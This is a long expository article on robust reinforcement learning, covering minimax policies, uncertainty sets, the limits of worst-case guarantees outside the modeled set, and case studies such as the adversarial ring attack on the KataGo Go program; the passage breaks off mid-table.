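# Why worst-case robustness guarantees reach only as far as the modeled uncertainty set

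## Minimax policies and uncertainty sets: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent usually trains in a simulator or on limited recorded data, and the world it later works in differs from both. A robot may be slightly heavier than its model, a road may be wetter, or another player may do something unexpected. Robust reinforcement learning tries to prepare for such differences. A designer specifies a collection of ways the world might differ from the best guess, and the agent looks for the behavior whose worst result over that collection is as good as possible. For every member of the collection, the agent will do at least that well on average.

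### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution over the states, and a transition kernel. The transition kernel, written P, gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

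A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be a plain table with one action per state, it can toss coins, and it can take into account everything that has happened so far. Running a policy under a kernel produces a stream of rewards, and the return is the expected discounted sum of that stream:

J(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

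One of Grand-Clément's examples has three states: a start, a good state with reward 1, and a bad state with reward 0. From the start, the agent presses one of two buttons. Button one leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise, and button two swaps these probabilities. Either way, the agent then returns to the start. If the agent knows that p = 1, it always presses button one and, with γ = 0.9, gets a return of about 4.74. If it knows that p = 0, it gets the same return by always pressing button two. But if it doesn't know p, it may not be able to tell which button is better.

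### Games, their value, and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is such a game if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Let μ be the strategy of the player who wants a high score, ν the strategy of the opponent, and R the score. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, in the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, reads:

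max over μ of min over ν of E[R(μ, ν)] = min over ν of max over μ of E[R(μ, ν)]

On the left-hand side, the maximizing player commits to a strategy and the opponent replies to it. On the right-hand side, the opponent commits first. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, and this shared number is the value of the game. This holds in general only if players can randomize. A player commits by fixing the probabilities of each move. In rock, paper, scissors, the opponent may know these probabilities, but not the throw itself until both hands are out.

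A strategy that attains the left-hand side is called a minimax policy. "Maximin" would be more exact for a player who maximizes, but "minimax" is the usual term. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax policy is to throw each shape a third of the time. Any reply then wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, so the average score is 0, which is the value of the game.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the amount above the value of the game that a best-responding opponent can win against the strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modeling opponents in card games, also measures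 a single strategy against the equilibrium value, whereas *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages the possible gains of both players. The two conventions can give different values for the same weakness, but both give zero at equilibrium.

The drawback of this safety is that uniform play averages 0 even against someone who always throws rock, when paper would win every round. Always playing paper is the best response to that opponent, but it has exploitability 1, because an opponent who catches on can win every round. *StratFormer* makes the same point about poker-like games, where a best response can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong. A minimax policy needs no such model, but it does need a list of what the opponent can do.

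### Nature as the second player

Estimation error is the reason to treat friction as a robot's opponent, even though friction has no intentions. Designers typically estimate a kernel from a finite set of observed transitions, so their best guess, the nominal model, is somewhat wrong. As Grand-Clément notes, it is unclear whether a policy that does well under the estimate would also do well under kernels close to it. One remedy is to collect every kernel whose probabilities lie within some distance ε of the estimated ones, and to look for a policy that does well under all of them. This collection is called an uncertainty set, or sometimes an ambiguity set, and is written U here. Its radius is ε, the largest distance it allows from the nominal model.

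The robust Markov decision process is then the problem

v_U = max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P)

The agent picks a policy, and an adversary, called "nature" in the literature, picks the kernel in U that is worst for that policy. The policy with the best worst-case value is the minimax policy for U, and v_U is its guaranteed value.

In the two-button example, let U contain exactly two kernels, p = 0 and p = 1, so that one button always works but the agent does not know which. A policy that always presses button one has a worst-case return of zero. Tossing a fair coin at every visit guarantees about 2.37 (again with γ = 0.9), and Grand-Clément shows that no policy that ignores the past can guarantee more. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, infer from where the agent lands which button works, and press that button forever. Its return is about 4.29 under either kernel, and this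 is the guaranteed value for this U.

That policy gets its extra return by relying on the working button staying the same. If the buttons swapped roles after the first round, the agent would keep pressing the dead one and end up with a return of 0.45, much worse than the naive coin-tosser's 2.37. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't cover this case because U contains no kernel that changes partway through.

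The agent's worst-case reward also depends on what nature observes before it chooses. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which nature sets one probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and a setting that lowers the expected reward from one of the agent's two actions raises it for the other. If nature observes the action before setting the probability, it can hold the agent's expected reward down to 55. If it must choose without observing the action, its best setting is 0.5 and the agent's expected reward is 75. The 20-point difference comes only from the order of events, since the states, rewards and range of probabilities are the same in both versions.

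The idea in this form is about twenty years old. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) traces earlier attempts back to 1973, when Satia and Lave confined the transition probabilities to a fixed polytope, a flat-sided region. In Iyengar's version, the decision maker chooses a policy, an adversary observes it, and the adversary then chooses the probabilities that minimize the reward. The journal version, Iyengar (2005), appeared in the same year as a longer paper by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, also motivated by estimation error. Their earlier short paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, set up a "game between the controller and nature" and showed how to solve it with little more computation than the ordinary problem, for uncertainty sets of a convenient shape. They concluded that their solutions tolerate arbitrary changes in the transition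 probabilities "within given sets". The formulation has hardly changed since. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its objective as worst-case performance over a predefined uncertainty set.

### Where the adversary acts, and how training imitates the game

In the textbook case, nature chooses the kernel, but designers have also let adversaries act at several other points. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter. An adversary can alter the dynamics, for instance by lengthening a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5 or changing the wind. It can alter the agent's observations, so that the policy receives a false state or reward while the true state stays the same. It can change an action after the agent selects it but before the robot carries it out. The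 adversary can also be another agent, as in a task where one robot arm tries to open a door while a second arm gets in its way.

These options overlap. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied an adversary who, with probability α at each step, replaces the agent's action with the worst one available. They proved that this game is a robust Markov decision process. With α = 0.1, its uncertainty set consists of every mixture that gives 90% weight to the original dynamics and rewards and 10% to those some other policy would have produced. They also interpreted the adversary physically. A sudden push resembles a brief loss of control, and a robot that weighs more than expected behaves as if a steady force opposed its motion.

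Someone has to set a limit in each case. The limit is α for Tessler and colleagues, the maximum distance between the reported and true states for false observations, and a range of lengths for the torso. These limits define the uncertainty set, even if nobody writes it as a set of kernels. Here, U also denotes sets of perturbations or opponents.

If U contains only a few kernels, a computer can try each one and keep the worst. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) explains that this becomes difficult for a large or continuous set. The usual solution is to train the adversary too. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin et al., 2024) describes a typical training loop. The agent picks an action, and the adversary picks the physical parameters for that step, such as a pendulum's mass and rod length, from the permitted range. The simulator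 produces the next state under those parameters and stores the result. The program then draws a batch of stored steps, adjusts the agent toward higher return and the adversary toward lower return, and repeats the loop.

This scheme, adversarial training, also goes back to 2005. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), Morimoto and Doya borrowed the external adversary from robust control theory that year, and Pinto and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks in 2017 as Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning.

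Training an agent and an adversary against each other approximates the minimax game, and how closely depends on the setting. For the seized-controls problem with exact calculations, Tessler and colleagues proved that alternating updates converge to the equilibrium value. They also remarked that the earlier deep-learning methods seem to work well in practice but lack theoretical guarantees. A neural-network adversary may fail to find the worst member of U, and the agent's score against that adversary is then higher than its true minimum over U.

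### An opponent who sees the hand

Even a perfect solution leaves another gap, which rock-paper-scissors shows without any learning. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot hand, built at the University of Tokyo, that always beats human players. A high-speed camera checks the shape of the human hand every 2 milliseconds. The software finds a fingertip, scans a line just behind it, and counts the changes between black and white to tell rock, paper and scissors apart. The robot then forms the winning shape. In the trial filmed at 3,000 frames per second, the human took about 60 milliseconds to finish the throw. The robot started about 30 milliseconds after the human and finished within another 30, so the two hands finished at almost the same time and people cannot see the delay.

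The minimax policy in rock-paper-scissors is to throw each shape at random a third of the time, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0. A human who plays this policy still loses every round to a robot that sees the human's hand before choosing its own. This is consistent with the minimax theorem, because the guarantee assumes that both players move at once, so the opponent can only choose one of three shapes or a random mixture of them. An opponent who sees the hand first can assign a reply to each shape, which makes 27 possible plans. Only the three plans that give the same reply whatever the human throws are available in the original game. The robot uses one of the other 24, and the value of the game for the human falls to −1 because every strategy loses every round against that plan.

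For a trained agent, U plays the same role as the rules in rock-paper-scissors. It defines what the opponent or the environment can do, and the minimax policy is the one with the best worst-case result over U. Unlike the rules of a game, though, U has to be written by the designers of the robot or trading program, who rely on data or judgment and sometimes consider what a computer can solve. Suppose they do this well and the guaranteed value v_U is correct. What can we infer from v_U about how the agent will perform when it meets something outside U?

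## What the guarantee says and what it assumes

Nothing follows from v_U alone about kernels outside U. The proof of the guarantee is one line long, and it shows why.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let π* be the minimax policy for U. Then, for every P in U,

J(π*, P) ≥ min over P′ in U of J(π*, P′) = v_U

The inequality holds because no member of a collection is smaller than its minimum, and the equality is the definition of v_U. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) call the same step "straightforward to verify" in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*.

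No kernel outside U appears in this line. Two teams that wrote down the same U for robots in different buildings would compute the same v_U, even if the first team's model left out only a doormat and the second team's left out only an open lift shaft.

The proof also does not require π* to be the best policy. Any policy's lowest return over U is a valid lower bound for that policy across U, and optimizing only raises the bound. So if training produces a suboptimal policy, its designers can still give a valid guarantee for it, provided they compute that policy's own worst case correctly.

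Even inside U, the floor applies only to the average, so a single run can end far below v_U. The floor also does not measure how good the policy is compared with others. An agent may earn its guaranteed 3 in a world where a different policy would have earned 8.5.

### When the set comes from data

Designers rarely know for sure that U contains the true kernel, which we can call P⁰. If they build U from recorded transitions, then U is itself random, because a different batch of data would have produced a different set, and with it a different policy and a different v_U. Grand-Clément sets the statistical version of the guarantee as an exercise:

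Pr[ J(π*, P⁰) ≥ v_U ] ≥ Pr[ P⁰ is in U ]

The theorem applies whenever U contains P⁰, so the guarantee holds with at least the probability that U contains P⁰. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) had already used this argument. They built a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β and found the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region. The policy performs at least as well as this worst case with confidence 1 − β or more. Schnitzer and colleagues set this confidence to 0.9999 in their experiments.

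A planner who treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities may get no comparable guarantee. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) gives a small example. The paper works with costs, so the planner's predicted cost is meant as an upper bound. In the example, the actual cost stays under the predicted cost with probability exactly 0.5 for every odd number of observations, and at most 0.75 for any number. With a suitable uncertainty set and enough data, by contrast, a planner can reach any confidence level below 1.

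The statistical guarantee is an inequality because the promise can hold even when U does not contain the true kernel. According to *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019), the promise holds if, at each state, the true kernel leads on average to next states at least as good as those the worst kernel in U leads to. "Good" here means the value the robust calculation assigns to a state. A road that is drier than any road in U usually does no harm. Petrik and Russell used this weaker condition to build smaller sets that still give a valid floor.

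"95% confidence" can mean two things. In the frequentist reading, the true kernel is fixed and the data are random, so the procedure yields a valid floor for at least 95% of the datasets it might have received. In the Bayesian reading, the dataset is fixed and the kernel is random, and the 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the designers' prior assumptions. Both readings require the observations to come from the kernel that the agent will later face. If a city resurfaces the road after the team has collected its data, the 95% applies only to the old road.

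### Five premises

The theorem is a fact about kernels and policies on paper. To apply it to a working robot, the designers need five further things to be true:

- The true kernel is in U.
- They really found the minimum over U.
- The policy that runs is the one they analyzed.
- The reward measures what matters.
- The model has the right states, actions, observations and timing.

Papers usually assume, often explicitly, that the true kernel is in U. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), for example, assumes a maximum distance between the true kernel and the estimated one, which designers can set from confidence intervals or domain knowledge. If the true kernel is within that distance, the robust value is a lower bound on the true value, but the calculation does not test whether the distance is right.

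The guarantee also requires the kernel to stay the same, unless U allows for change, as the swapped buttons showed. However, Grand-Clément proved that a changing kernel does no more damage than the worst fixed one when the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action and the policy ignores the past.

For a general U, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below some threshold can be NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Designers therefore approximate, but an approximation that misses the worst kernel overstates the floor. Schnitzer and colleagues instead replaced the exact set with a larger, simpler one that contains it, which can lower the floor but cannot raise it. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the exact calculation gave a robust value of 0.73 in 2,536 seconds. A crude enlargement gave 0.65 in 6 seconds,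 and a finer one gave 0.73 in 44 seconds. All three values are valid floors, though the crude one is lower than necessary.

The guaranteed minimum return applies only to the policy that was analyzed, and small changes to that policy can eliminate it. Grand-Clément notes that randomized policies may be hard to explain to practitioners, for example in healthcare, so someone might reasonably replace the coin toss with a fixed choice. In the two-button problem, that change lowers the guaranteed return from about 2.37 to 0.

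The guarantee applies to the return, which includes only what the reward measures. If the reward has no term for scratched walls, a robot can fully meet the guarantee and still scratch every wall. Designers can also include uncertain rewards in the set, a case Grand-Clément describes as somewhat easier than uncertain transitions, but this helps only with consequences that someone thought to include in the reward.

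The last assumption is about the form of the model. Grand-Clément's notes assume finite lists of states and actions, time that advances in steps, and Markov transitions. Schnitzer and colleagues also take the list of states as known. A kernel over such a list is a table with one column for each possible next state. Switching to another kernel in U can move probability between columns, but it can't add a column. If "the floor has collapsed" is not on the list, no kernel in U gives it any probability, however large the radius. The assumption that time advances in steps matters too, since the rock-paper-scissors robot won every round by moving about 30 milliseconds late.

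### A ramp and a corridor

A delivery robot can reach its destination by a ramp or by a corridor. The ramp gives a return of 10, or −20 if the robot slips. The corridor is slower and gives a return of 3. The designers know only that the slip probability p lies between 0.05 and 0.30, so the uncertainty set U contains one kernel for each value of p in that range.

The expected return of the ramp is

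10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

which is 8.5 at p = 0.05 and 1 at p = 0.30. The corridor earns 3 under every kernel in U, so the minimax policy takes the corridor and v_U = 3. Tossing a coin between the two routes doesn't help, because any chance of taking the ramp pulls the worst case below 3.

Now suppose that the corridor has a fire door, which is sometimes shut. A robot that meets a shut door ends up with a return of −10. The designers had never seen the door shut, so they fixed its probability, q, at zero. The corridor's real expected return is

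3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q

At q = 0.5 this is −3.5, while taking the ramp would have earned 1 even when it was most slippery. The theorem is still correct because no kernel in U has q above zero.

The robustness calculation put the robot in front of that door. A designer who planned with a single best guess, say p = 0.175 in the middle of the range, would have expected 4.75 from the ramp and sent the robot there, where the door makes no difference. Planning for the worst case takes 3.75 off the ramp's score and nothing off the corridor's, because U has a range for p but only one value for q. In general, minimax can go wrong because it marks down each option for the uncertainty that the designers wrote into the model, which favors options that depend on whatever the model treats as certain.

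Extra caution about the ramp can make the robot switch to the door. The minimax robot takes the ramp as long as the upper limit for p stays below about 0.23, so a team that raises the limit from 0.20 to 0.30 to be safe makes its robot depend on the door. If the team had also let q range from 0 to 0.16, the robot would have gone back to the ramp.

It is still reasonable to rely on things that are certain. If the door really is always open, the corridor is a sensible choice. If the missing risk affected both routes equally, it would not change which one the robot prefers. The choice can go wrong when the missing risk belongs to the option that looks safest, which may look that way because the model omits the risk.

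Economists met a version of this problem in monetary policy. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims (2001) reviewed work that looked for interest-rate rules robust to errors in a model's coefficients. The models left out the fact that nominal interest rates can't fall far below zero, and the role of government budgets in setting the price level. Sims thought these omissions mattered much more than errors in the coefficients, and objected to "giving careful attention to minor sources of uncertainty, while ignoring major sources". He worried that the "rhetoric of robustness" would draw attention away from the awkward questions. Sims was criticizing what researchers choose to study. In the ramp and corridor examples there is a further problem, because the optimization itself pushes the solution toward what the model leaves out. Sims still welcomed minimax as one tool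 for assessing uncertainty.

A forest model shows a similar weakness without an adversary. Carlson and Doyle (1998), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, modeled trees on a 32-by-32 grid where a spark burns the whole connected patch it lands in. Given the probability of a spark at each place, they arranged the gaps between trees to maximize the average amount of timber that survived. The optimized layouts had small patches where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare, and more than 90% of the grid could still hold trees after a fire. But when sparks fall evenly over a forest designed for a different pattern, each patch's chance of burning grows in proportion to its size. In a randomly planted forest, it makes no difference where sparks tend to fall. Carlson and Doyle maximized an average, so their result is only a parallel to minimax, but it suggests that the weakness comes from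 optimizing hard against a particular description of the hazards, whether the goal is the best average or the best worst case.

### How much a near miss can cost

If the true kernel lies outside U but very close to it, a standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far performance can fall below the guarantee. The lemma measures closeness by L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two kernels' next-state probabilities for a given state and action. Moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another gives an L1 distance of 0.02, because one entry falls by 0.01 and another rises by 0.01.

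The corridor shows how much a single step can reduce the expected return. Changing q from 0 to 0.5 is an L1 distance of 1. The two outcomes, 3 and −10, are 13 apart, so the expected return falls by 6.5, which is half the distance times the gap. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the general form of this rule: the averages of any function under two distributions differ by at most half the L1 distance between the distributions times the function's range.

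To extend this to many steps, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that the deployed kernel P′ is within L1 distance ε of some member P of U at every state and action. The value of a state then lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so one step's error changes the expected value of the next state by at most εR_max/(2(1 − γ)). That next state is one step away, which brings in a factor of γ. The error can recur at every step, and adding up the discounted repeats multiplies the total by 1/(1 − γ). Since J(π*, P) is at least v_U,

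J(π*, P′) ≥ v_U − γεR_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

Outside U, the guarantee weakens gradually. How quickly it weakens depends mostly on the discount factor, because 1 − γ appears squared in the denominator of the bound. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the largest possible return is 100. At a distance of ε = 0.001 from U, the agent is still guaranteed a return of at least v_U − 4.95. At a distance of 0.02, the guaranteed return falls to v_U − 99, which is too low to be of much use.

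Part of that 99 comes from the formula. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They tracked how much the two predicted distributions still overlap, and found the largest loss that can really occur. For R_max = 1 it is

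1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

| γ | ε | Largest possible return | Limit from the simulation lemma | Largest loss that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The corrected figure for ε = 0.02 is still half of the maximum possible return. With γ = 0.99, keeping the loss below a tenth of that return requires a distance of at most about 0.0022, which means the model can misplace only about one part in 900 of the probability at each step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* takes Lobel and Parr's result to suggest that further progress has to come from how people train their models, because tightening the analysis would bring little further improvement.

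Lobel and Parr used a two-state example to prove that their limit is exact. In the model, an agent in the good state receives a reward of 1 per step and stays there forever, for a return of 100. In the real system, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a dead state that gives no reward and has no exit, and its return is about 50. The most damaging error of a given size is thus to leave out a small chance of permanent failure.

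To use the lemma in practice, a team needs a value for ε, the distance between U and a kernel that nobody has fully observed. A team that could justify a value for ε could have enlarged U by that distance from the start.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily correct a mismatch between the model and the real system. Ramani studied a planner who can't sample the real system and instead samples a stand-in, such as a simulator. The bound on how much worse the resulting policy does than the best possible one has two parts. The first comes from having finitely many samples, and it shrinks to zero as samples accumulate and the planner reduces the uncertainty set's radius to match. The second is proportional to the distance between the stand-in's random disturbances and the real ones. It doesn't depend on the number of samples or the radius, so running the simulator for longer doesn't reduce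 it.

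## Failures inside the set, in the implementation and outside the set

The bounds above concern a deployed kernel that lies outside U. Agents trained for the worst case can also fail for reasons unrelated to the boundary of U, and people tend to call all of these failures a lack of robustness. We can tell them apart by asking whether the opponent, kernel or perturbation that beat the agent was in U, and whether the policy that ran was the one the designers analyzed.

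Suppose the delivery robot's designers promise an average return of 3, but the robot earns 1. Perhaps training stopped too early, so the robot still takes the ramp, and the ramp is as slippery as U allows. This is a solution error. The environment is in U and the robot is running the policy its designers trained, but that policy isn't the minimax policy, and its worst-case average return over U is 1.

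Or perhaps the designers found the minimax policy, but a programmer swapped two route numbers while copying it to the robot. The robot again takes the ramp and earns 1, but this time the failure is an implementation error, because the robot isn't running the policy that the designers analyzed.

Finally, the robot may take the corridor as planned and find the fire door shut about 15% of the time. Its average return is again 1. This is a model error, not a mistake in training or copying, because U contains no kernel with a shut door.

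The return alone can't tell these cases apart.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

Go is useful for studying solution errors because its rules leave almost nothing out. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. They capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. U is the set of all strategies that make legal moves, and the legal moves are known. A minimax policy exists, and it would win at least half its games on average against any opponent if the players swapped colors between games. Nobody can compute it because the game has around 10^172 possible states.

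KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of positions searched per move, called visits, measures how much computation the program uses. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, so one might expect KataGo to be hard to exploit.

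In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this by training a second network only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. When their adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network instead of its own. The adversary began with random weights and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions and versions that searched more.

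The resulting adversary won nearly every game against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary used 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

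The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The trick also worked when the researcher gave the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

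These win rates give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a win rate of 97.3% is an average score of 0.946 per game. If each side plays each color equally often, the value of the match is 0 by symmetry, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1 on the same scale.

The adversary only placed stones and passed, like any other player, so it was a member of U. KataGo ran as trained. Its losses therefore came from a large solution error, in a program that beats every human when they play normally. Nobody had guaranteed a minimum level of performance for KataGo, but anyone who had inferred one from its record against strong opponents would have been badly wrong. Strong opponents are a small part of U, and no strong player would use the strategy that beat KataGo.

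### Three defenses

If the attack is inside U, KataGo's developers can add it to the training games. In December 2022, they began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one later network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the defended networks. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

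Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this defense for longer and tested two others. By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on more than twice as many ring positions as the network in the earlier test, but a new adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack too. Another adversary, using a longer, larger ring, then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but won less often when KataGo searched more.

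For the next defense, they retrained KataGo and the adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until it beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it beat the new KataGo or reached its compute limit. During KataGo's turn, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. With a modest amount of search, the final network almost always beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which was trained after the final network, won 42% of games against it even when the network used 65,536 visits. Training this adversary took about a quarter as much compute as training the network.

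The ninth adversary had developed alongside its opponent, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against only the final network. They started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, but it still found a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the network's training compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where it stopped improving.

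The last defense changed the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail on large groups. So the researchers trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to the level of top human players. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. This rules out convolution as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues think the cause is probably self-play, where the program trains only against opponents that play the way it does.

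A human can easily see that the different rings are the same trick, but each defended network learned to handle the rings it had seen and then lost to slightly different ones. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the arms race, finding the next attack took 18 times as much computing as the defense. The difficulty lies in the guarantee's inner minimum, because a policy can't improve against the worst member of U until something finds that member.

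Still, attacks took more resources against the defended programs, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They also suggest methods that search for an equilibrium more directly than self-play does. Under the rules of Go, a policy with no such weakness does exist.

### A dispute about scoring

Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had found an easier one, which started an argument about which rules KataGo was playing by. In this attack, the adversary secures a corner and scatters a few weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go, KataGo gets no points for territory that still has enemy stones in it, so the adversary wins with its corner. The adversary won 99.9%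 of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

After both players have passed, humans normally agree on which stones are dead (unable to escape capture) and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won these games easily under that scoring. In an online discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo was playing by human rules and that the attack abused a technicality. If so, KataGo was playing a different game from the one being scored, and the fault was in the choice of game rather than in KataGo's policy.

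Wang replied that it was "a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of". KataGo trained under many variants of the rules and receives the current variant as an input. The variant in these matches was at least as common in its training as any other. That variant removes dead stones only inside territory whose borders the opponent couldn't capture even with unlimited moves in a row, and KataGo's territory in the published games didn't qualify. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents. Another commenter accepted most of this but doubted that such positions came up often enough in training for the network to learn from them.

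KataGo's behavior with search supports Wang's reading. A little search is enough for KataGo to find that passing would let the adversary pass and win, so it plays on. If it had been playing to win under human scoring, searching further ahead would have given it no reason to stop passing. The early pass was therefore a solution error under the rules KataGo was set to play by.

The commenter still has a point about how much the error matters. It doesn't harm someone who only plays human-scored games, because for that person the match results measure the wrong thing. The ring attack doesn't have this problem, since the adversary actually captures the stones.

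### Attacks that keep pushing the same way

Robots provide a less obvious case of solution error. Many robust training methods let an adversary falsify what the agent observes, or alter its action, by at most some amount ε at each step. Call the change at step t the perturbation p_t. The per-step budget is then

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε

This lets the adversary push hard left at one step and hard right at the next. Real disturbances such as wind usually change more slowly, so Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, added a limit on how much the perturbation can change between steps:

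‖p_t − p_{t+1}‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so going from a full push left to a full push right takes at least ten steps. Perturbations that satisfy both limits are called temporally coupled.

An attacker under both limits can do nothing that an attacker under the budget alone couldn't do. The coupled attacks are a subset of the original ones, and the worst case over a subset can't be worse than the worst case over the whole. A true minimax policy for the per-step budget would therefore keep its guaranteed value against every coupled attack. (A coupled attacker has to remember its last push, but so can an attacker under the budget alone.)

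The trained agents did not behave like minimax policies. Liang and colleagues tested them on five simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, and trained fresh attackers against each finished agent. An agent trained with WocaR, one of the best earlier methods, stayed fairly steady under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones. Their method, GRAD, trains a growing population of agents and coupled attackers against each other. It scored 45% more on average than the strongest earlier method under coupled attacks on observations. In a variant that ties each perturbation to the average of the last ten, the humanoid scored 2,736 with GRAD, 2,017 with WocaR and 1,573 with another adversarially trained method.

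They also varied ε̄. The coupled attacker hurt the WocaR agent most at a small ε̄ of 0.02, and the agent's score rose as they loosened the limit. With perfect attackers, the score could only fall or stay the same, because loosening the limit adds attacks and removes none. The attackers with more freedom must therefore have missed damaging attacks available to them, so the score under the strongest ordinary attack anyone had found was higher than the agent's true worst-case score.

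All of this depends on the test budget being no larger than the training budget. Otherwise the attack would be outside U and the failure would be a model error. For attacks on observations the budgets match, because Liang and colleagues reused the values of ε from the earlier methods. But GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps depending on the task, while one family of earlier methods trained for 2 or 10 million, so some of GRAD's lead may come from longer training. That weakens the comparison between methods, but it doesn't put the attacks outside U.

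The classification is less clear for attacks on actions. One baseline for these attacks was the method of Tessler and colleagues, in which an adversary chooses the action in the agent's place with probability α at each step. An attacker who slightly changes every action is outside the set this method models, so a loss to such an attacker may be a model error.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, measured safety directly. Their simulated balls and cars earn rewards for circling or running and incur a safety cost when they enter a hazardous area or break a speed limit. The table gives the average cost for an agent trained against an attacker that tries to raise this cost, with the same per-step budget for both attackers:

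| Task | No attack | Attacker it trained against | Coupled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
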